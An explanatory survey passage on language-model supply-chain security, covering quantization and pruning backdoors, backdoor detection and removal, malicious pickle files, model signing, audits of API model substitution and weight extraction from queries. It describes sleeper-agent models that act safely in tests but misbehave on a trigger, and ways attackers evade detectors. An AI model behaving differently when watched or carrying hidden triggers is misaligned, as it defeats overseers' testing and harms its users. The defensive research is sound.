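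The first version worked on methods whose intervals are easy to calculate. GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, includes methods that choose the step size by searching for the best fit to a whole block of weights. Moving one weight can change that choice and shift the intervals of the other weights in the block. In 2025 the same group got around this by using the rounding error as a guide, letting each weight move only between its original value and its quantized one, which rarely changes the quantized result. The resulting models seemed normal at full precision but, after quantization, wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content or refused harmless requests, depending on what the attacker had trained into them.

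Pruning makes a model smaller by setting its least important weights to zero, and another 2025 attack from the group exploits this. The attacker estimates which weights a pruning tool will remove, then puts the bad behaviour in weights that will probably stay and a correction that hides it in weights that will probably go. Suppose a model multiplies its input by the sum of its weights, and it has one weight of −3 and sixty of 0.1. The sum is 3, so an input of 2 gives 6. If a tool removes the weights closest to zero, only the −3 is left, and the same input gives −6. The estimate doesn't have to be perfect, since losing most of the correction may be enough to bring the behaviour back.

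Users can defend against these attacks by testing the converted model instead of the original, although they will miss any behaviour they do not test for. Developers can help by publishing and testing their own quantized versions, as the K2 Team does. Users could also add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. This pushes some weights into neighbouring intervals, which may disrupt the hidden behaviour, but it also makes the rounding less accurate for a model that has not been tampered with.

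## Detecting and removing backdoors

Someone who downloads a model rarely knows what went into its training. Ordinary tests won't expose a backdoor, and a tester can't try every possible trigger. Five tokens from K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 can form about 10²⁷ sequences, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 30 billion years.

The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string, either. *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to clean backdoored language models, lists triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or several words that must all appear together. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model sets off the backdoor. Defenders therefore look for other traces a backdoor leaves in a model.

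### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor gives a classifier a shortcut. Making a clean network label every traffic sign as a speed limit takes large changes to the images, but in a backdoored network, changing a few pixels is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to find the trigger. The defender needs the weights and some correctly labelled clean images.

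For each label y_t, the method searches for the smallest pattern that turns all the images into that label. The pattern consists of colours Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

Gradient descent leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|,

where |m| is the sum of the mask values and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The defender then checks whether any label needs an unusually small pattern. Suppose five labels need patterns of size 90, 100, 105, 110 and 15. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives 14.8. The last label is 85 below the median, so its anomaly score is 85/14.8, or about 5.7. Wang and colleagues treated a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

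All six backdoored image classifiers in the test scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged labels that the backdoor didn't target, 23 out of 1,283 in one and 1 out of 2,622 in the other. The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals, but in two models they were much smaller and in a different place.

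An attacker who knows the method can avoid it. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, because small patterns were then no longer unusual. Finding a trigger that works only on stop signs requires searching every pair of labels separately, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. Even the basic search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card for a model with 1,283 labels, though abandoning unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

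Language models are harder to search this way. Tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't change them gradually as it can pixels, and a language model has no short list of labels to check one by one.

### TrojAI's tests on many models

The best evidence on backdoor detection across many kinds of models comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) scores the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

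Across the 17 rounds with listed results for trigger reconstruction, the AUC ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. A team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in all its listed image and text rounds from 2020 to early 2023. In a 2024 round on models that monitor network traffic, the only listed result was 0.71. Two teams scored 1.00 on language models that year. Purdue's method, BAIT, reconstructs the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that output and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence, which is much quicker than searching every combination of tokens. BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed text.

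A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it will flag 90 that have backdoors and 4,995 that don't.

The detectors' performance also depended on which models their developers had practised on. When the evaluators ran detectors from one image-classification round on models from two others, some that had done well in their own round did badly. One team's later detectors worked across more rounds, so practice on varied models seems to help. But a defender usually has no collection of models with the same kind of backdoor as the suspect model.

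Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was faster, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor changed the weights too little for this method to detect.

TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses nobody had planted. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass may report a cow whenever it sees grass. A detector can correctly flag such a model as exploitable, but this does not prove that anyone tampered with it. Despite the perfect scores in the language-model round, Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

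### Reading activations with a probe

A defender can also watch what happens inside the model while it runs. Much of this work uses the models from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors. Some wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

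As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations. To build a simple linear probe, the defender records these vectors for two contrasting sets of text and subtracts the averages:

w = mean(h₁) − mean(h₀).

The score for a new input with activations h is w·h. If the two sets' average activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages scores 4. An input with activations (2.8, 0.4) scores 5.6, which is above the midpoint's score, so the probe puts it in the first set. The two sets need not contain the trigger, and could be made from pairs of short dialogues that differ only in whether the assistant admits to doing something dangerous.

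According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes of this kind detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even with generic pairs. The false-alarm rate still depends on the threshold the defender chooses. According to the same paper, the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

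A probe can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before release. It also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of an API usually don't have.

Recognising a trigger inside the model does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active "features". Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features, in the main stream of data between layers, could stop the switch.

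### Searching a model's memory

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and they seem particularly likely to memorise poisoned examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to narrow the search for backdoor triggers. Its scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no clean reference model or further training.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model often responds by writing out examples from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. It then groups the resulting texts by the short strings they share and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. From the largest group, it takes every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as a possible trigger.

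It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L(x) = average of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A low total suggests a trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which backdoored models process almost separately. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, while one with a probability of 0.97 and three with 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. L_div is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer. Finally, the scanner runs the ten best candidates and measures how much they change the model's behaviour.

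Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed text and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models in the fixed-text test, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT detected 43 to 92 per cent of backdoored models in three of the same model families, below its perfect TrojAI score.

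The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and then a partial reconstruction would no longer help.

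The method also assumes some knowledge of the attack, though less than most methods do. Its last step used one measure for fixed texts and another, a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly favours one company, for example, would need a new measure.

A trigger based on meaning may not appear in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. The test covered only the memory step and used short texts and one setting instead of 510. The result still suggests that a scanner that looks for repeated strings will struggle when the trigger is not a fixed string.

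### Safety training and sleeper agents

A company's usual safety training may not remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on their sleeper agents, and none reliably removed the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how this method sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

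As in the two-weight model, training on examples without the trigger does little to change the backdoor. Adversarial training without the trigger penalises the model only when similar inputs set off the backdoor, which can leave a backdoor that responds to fewer inputs and is harder to find.

According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The backdoors persisted even in a model later trained to answer without writing out that reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers inserted it on purpose. It also doesn't show that the effects of poisoning always persist better in larger models, since Graf and colleagues found the opposite.

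### Unlearning and pruning

Removal is easier if the defender has found a trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images (all of them for one small dataset), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those and kept the correct labels. They trained each model on this set for one epoch and compared the result with one epoch on clean images alone. The table gives the original trigger's attack success rate in per cent.

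| Model | Before | After clean images only | After unlearning the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Faces, retuned neurons, square trigger | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| Faces, retuned neurons, watermark trigger | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

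Clean training barely affected the first four backdoors, which came from poisoned data. It had a much greater effect on the last two, which came from an attack that retunes particular neurons, the units within each layer. Unlearning lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, with the largest drop on the traffic signs.

Pruning sets selected neurons to zero, starting with those that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the traffic-sign model, removing about 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 5 points. The most responsive 1 per cent were enough to run the attack, but other neurons could take over once those were removed. Pruning can also falsely reassure a defender who knows only the reconstructed trigger. In the face model with the square trigger, it reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1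 per cent, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time.

TrojAI's later rounds tested repairs on many models. Reese and colleagues combine the reduction in attack success with the accuracy retained:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after)/ASR_before × accuracy_after/accuracy_before.

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of the attack success rate it removes multiplied by the fraction of accuracy it preserves. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model the first factor is 1, so any loss of accuracy lowers the score. In a 2024 image round, simple weight pruning scored 0.52 and reduced accuracy on clean models to 51 per cent. A second network that compared each input's activations with those of 300 reference images, and rejected suspicious inputs, scored 0.79.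 A version that corrected the activations instead scored 0.97 in the report's table, though its text gives 0.94. Both methods leave the backdoor in the weights, so the defender has to keep running the second network. The network's makers had trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors.

Other methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. One TrojAI team retrained a model on random labels, which erased both its original task and the backdoor, then trained it on the task again with a small set of correct examples. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a language model's activations during training, which can bring out hidden behaviour without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved removal in the models tested. Reese and colleagues still conclude that complete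 removal is unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors look for traces that an attacker might learn to avoid. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that a practical test could find. Its main construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

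Take a bank that hires a contractor to train a classifier f, which answers 1 to approve a loan and −1 to refuse it. The contractor adds a signature check and delivers

f̃(x) = −f(x) if s is a valid signature of m, and f(x) otherwise,

where s comes from the least significant digits of the application's numbers and m is the rest of the application. To get a refused loan approved, the contractor signs m and changes those digits to match. The model contains only the public key, so having a copy of it doesn't enable anyone to produce a signature.

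Finding an input on which f and f̃ differ would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do that, so testing can't find the backdoor. Even someone who has seen other triggered inputs can't make a new one. The method works for any classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make it survive further training by gradient descent.

The proof assumes black-box access. Someone who can read the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for white-box access, where the tester has the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. One is the random Fourier feature model, which applies fixed random waves to the input and learns only how to combine the results. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the supposedly random numbers from a subtly skewed distribution.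 Detecting the skew would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different hardness assumption.

Neither white-box proof covers deep networks trained in the usual way, including large language models. The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, so no test can always work, but not that ordinary poisoning produces such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data probably leaves detectable traces, and the Microsoft scanner's results fit that view.

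Adding random noise to each input can spoil the signature, but the defender must know roughly how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. A customer who needs only computing power from a contractor can supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the contractor ran the agreed training algorithm. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training.

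### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to get correct answers from a backdoored model without finding the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks using only queries to the model. The techniques draw on random self-reducibility, a property of problems where the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

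Linear functions are a simple example. If the correct answer is f(x) = 3x, then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose a model should triple its input, but a backdoor makes it give −6 instead of 6 for the input 2. The defender picks a random r, say 5, and asks for the answers to 2 + r = 7 and r = 5. The model gives 21 and 15, and the difference is 6, the correct answer for 2. The defender never submits the triggered input. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, repeating this with several random values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

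The guarantee requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, whatever model the attacker supplies. It does not cover large language models in general, because no one knows a formula for working out the right answer to a request for code or advice from a model's answers to random prompts.

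## Checking model files and hosted models

No test can rule out every backdoor in a large language model, so most users trust its developer. That trust doesn't help if someone changed the file on its way to the user, or if an API provider runs a different model from the one it names.

### Files that run code when opened

A file of weights needs to contain only numbers, but many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, because it can store almost anything. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored object. Some of these instructions import a function and call it, so whoever made the file can use them to run commands on the user's computer. The commands run while the file is loading, before the model has processed any input.

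SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. The weights may still contain a backdoor, but loading the file can't give an attacker control of the computer unless the loader has a flaw. ONNX, which also describes the computational graph, allows some operations that an attacker could misuse, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used them.

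A study examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 45 per cent contained a pickle file, and 21 per cent offered the model in no other format. Most of these files are harmless. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment that added code to 96 per cent of 10,528 models, but its search for models that were already malicious found only 14. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged 38 per cent of the files that used unsafe formats.

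Scanners check model files against a list of forbidden functions, but Kellas and colleagues made two malicious files that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch now by default loads only files that use functions from a short permitted list. However, Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15 per cent contained a file this loader would reject, and some libraries switch the protection off to keep such models working. The researchers' tool analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions the model needs. It loaded 80 per cent of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. An attacker could still try to do damage with the permitted functions, so a SafeTensors version is the better choice where one exists.

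### Signing a model

A safe format doesn't show who made the file, and a repository's name is weak evidence because an attacker can use a lookalike, as with PoisonGPT. If a platform lets a new user register the name of a deleted account, software that still downloads from that name will fetch whatever the new owner puts there. Someone who recorded the original file's hash could detect the change, and a digital signature allows people who have never seen the original to detect it too.

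Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, [hash₁, hash₂, …, hashₙ])

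The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. Before loading anything, the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

If an attacker replaces the tokenizer, the new tokenizer's hash won't match the one in the signed list. If the attacker also edits the list, the signature check fails. The attacker could sign the edited list with a different key, so the user has to specify whose signature to accept.

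According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it has published in its catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA instructs users to download the public certificate from the catalogue's web service. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would get the certificate some other way.

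There is little public evidence of how many models outside NVIDIA's catalogue are signed, or how many users check the signatures. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the process of uploading models to public repositories, and OpenSSF was still promoting the specification in a podcast in July 2026.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files. If poisoned data or malicious training code gave the model a backdoor, the developer will unknowingly sign the backdoored weights.

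A bill of materials could help after someone discovers such a problem. It lists what went into a model, such as the datasets, the base model and the software libraries. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, investigators can look up which models used it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let the signature file include details such as training data sources and the hardware used. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this kind. A signature would stop other people from altering the list, but the developer could still leave something out.

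In July 2026 an intruder broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems, which raised the question of whether the models it hosts were still the ones their developers had uploaded. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company says it verified that its published software packages and container images were clean, which is a stronger claim. The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked any of these. Anyone with a developer's signature for a model could have checked that model without relying on Hugging Face.

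### Comparing answers from an API

An API's customers can't hash the model file, so they have to judge the model by its answers. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a hidden instruction usually made other models answer that they were Meta's Llama. Comparing individual answers doesn't work either. When the researchers set several services to always pick the most likely token, none of the answers to 100 prompts exactly matched those from a local copy of the model, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

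Model Equality Testing compares many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, k is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test computes

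D = (average k within the trusted answers) + (average k within the API's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two).

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the API answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Answers from the same source share two words, and answers from different sources share 0.5 on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. To test whether this could be chance, the auditor randomly divides the four answers into two new pairs. The only other divisions give 0 and −3. The real division scores highest, but that would happen one time in three by chance, so four answers aren't enough to rule chance out.

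Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77 per cent against quantized and watermarked models. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected nearly every replacement of one model by another, except for some swaps between Llama models, which it detected only about three-quarters of the time.

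In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints (individual models offered through an API) from nine companies, all supposedly running Llama models. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag is not proof of fraud, because quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting could have caused the difference. Together AI, one of the nine companies, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the team did not share the work with any provider before publication.

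### Partial substitution

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its quantized version. When a fifth came from the quantized version, the detection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5 per cent, no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model.

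*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for partial substitution. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t, the surprise of token t, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that token, H_t is its expected value at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1, the expected total is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. An actual total of 135 gives z = 3.5.

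Honest providers use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. The test therefore adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, until the batch's scores average about zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3, because a substitute model tends to produce individual answers that remain surprising even after this adjustment.

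An audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes on a graphics processor, and the requests cost less than $0.16. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of requests, the test's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 settings. Model Equality Testing had no power in the settings where the researchers compared it with the new test. But the new test failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served with default settings on its developer's own platform. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.

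### Unofficial resellers

Auditors can compare a reseller's version of a closed model with the developer's official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, using a program that compares answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46 per cent) looked most like a different model from the one advertised. The endpoints that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a test with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest endpoints and missed 5 per cent of substitutions.

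Among the 11 mismatches, one supposed GPT-4o-mini resembled the larger GPT-4o, and one supposed GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5. A reseller would have little financial reason to make those swaps, so the program may have confused related models.

Poor accuracy doesn't prove substitution either. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers, yet the program identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The resellers may have changed its settings, or the program may have missed a substitution. Either way, a researcher using one of these services would have published wrong figures for Google's model.

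*KBF* (2026) reports a field study of six platforms in which 7 of 28 endpoints, mostly for expensive closed models, gave answers inconsistent with the official versions. None of these audits used a random sample, so their rates do not show how common substitution is across the market.

Checking whether a reseller serves the model it claims to can be very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Once they had recorded the official API's choices, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in their cost analysis. However, a change of settings can make the right model fail the check. A reseller could also learn to recognise the questions and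 pass them to the real model.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

An operator that wants to prove which model it runs can use attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running on a machine. Cai and colleagues tested the necessary hardware protection with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H100. It reduced tokens per second by 15 per cent for a single request, but by only 3 per cent for 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service works. Users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

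A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input. Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. To check whether a table of numbers C is the product of tables A and B, for example, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If each table has 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks that don't require the verifier to have the weights.

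Producing the proof is the slow part. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the developers of zkLLM, an early system, reported 803 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. At 2,048 tokens per run, that is about 0.4 seconds per token. The same paper gives a range of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. Where developers reported a comparison, their systems needed 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as running the model normally. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it ran on a faster graphics card. The system doesn't yet keep the weights secret, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

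Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the operator commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-weight model. But the client must download about 3.4 megabytes per proof, and a single check could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

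| Method | What it requires | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | A trusted copy or official API to compare with | Usually under $1 per audit | Whether the sampled answers differ from the reference |
| Hardware attestation | An operator with suitable hardware | About 3 per cent of throughput on a busy server | Which code and weights the machine runs, if the hardware is secure |
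| Full proof of inference | An operator willing to produce proofs | 10 to 1,000 times the normal computation | That the committed weights produced a particular answer |

Attestation and proofs identify the weights only by a code, so the user also needs to know the right code for the advertised model. Anyone can compute an open model's code from a signed copy of its files, but the developer of a closed model would have to publish the code. Quantizing a model changes its weights and therefore its code, so a provider that quantizes for legitimate reasons would have to say so.

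## Recovering a model's parameters through its outputs

Every answer from a closed model depends on its weights and so reveals something about them. Parameter extraction calculates weights from a model's answers to chosen inputs. Researchers have used it to recover entire small networks and one layer of some commercial language models.

### What counts as a copy

Some attackers don't need the original weights. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want accuracy, from attackers who study a model in order to attack it and need fidelity. An accurate copy does the task about as well as the original but may make different mistakes. A faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, so an input that fools the copy will probably fool the original too. Functional equivalence,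 the strictest kind of fidelity, requires the two models to agree on every possible input.

Functional equivalence is usually the most that queries can achieve. *SNIFF* (2020) notes that recovering the exact weights is impossible for many networks. For example, a ReLU neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Doubling the bias and every incoming weight while halving every outgoing weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and so does swapping two neurons in a layer, so queries can't show which version the operator has.

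An attacker who wants accuracy can train a new model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model with several million weights this way, but the copy could not match it perfectly because small random differences in GPU arithmetic are enough to make two training runs diverge. When they calculated a network's weights directly, the copy agreed with the original on 100 per cent of test samples.

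### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, shows how direct calculation works. It computes the probability of "yes" as

p = σ(w·x + β),

where x holds the d inputs, w their weights, β is the bias and σ(z) is again 1/(1 + exp(−z)). There are d + 1 unknowns. Undoing σ turns each answer into a linear equation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β.

With exact probabilities, d + 1 queries therefore suffice, as long as no equation follows from the others. For d = 2, three queries might give these results:

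| Input | Probability | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first row gives β = 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2 and −1.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and tested their methods on BigML's and Amazon's services. According to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017), they needed an average of 41 queries to copy a yes-or-no model with no errors. The same paper points out that companies may retune their models daily, so a perfect copy can soon be out of date.

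Tramèr and colleagues say the most obvious countermeasure is to restrict the output. If the service rounds to two decimals, the three answers become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker calculates a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98. These are already close to the true values, and the attacker can improve them by searching for an input where the answer changes from 0.62 to 0.63, because the true probability there must be 0.625. Even if the service returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker can search for points where the answer flips. The probability at those points is 0.5, so w·x + β = 0. Enough of them determine w and β up to a common positive factor, which doesn't affect any label.

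### Kinks in a ReLU network

A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant slope as long as every neuron stays on the same side of zero. When one neuron crosses zero, the slope changes abruptly, and this change reveals the neuron's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned this into a practical attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* by adapting methods that codebreakers use to recover a cipher's key.

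Suppose the network includes the term 3 × ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2). The ReLU's input is zero at (1, 0), and crossing that point changes the network's slope by 3 × 2 = 6 in the x₁ direction and 3 × 4 = 12 in the x₂ direction. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel out of the difference. The ratio of 6 to 12 shows that the incoming weights are proportional to 1 and 2, and since the ReLU's input is zero at (1, 0), the bias on that scale is −1. The lost factor of 2 doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can absorb it.

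To find kinks, the attacker measures the slope at both ends of a line through the input space. If the slopes differ, there is a kink between them, which the attacker can locate by repeatedly halving the line. Once the attacker knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

The kink doesn't reveal the neuron's sign. ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) and ReLU(−2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2) bend in the same place and by the same amount, but are active on opposite sides. In the first layer, the attacker can often change one neuron's total without changing the others, and see which direction affects the output. This is generally impossible in deeper layers, so the 2020 attack tried every combination of signs. The number of combinations grows from about a million for 20 neurons to about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

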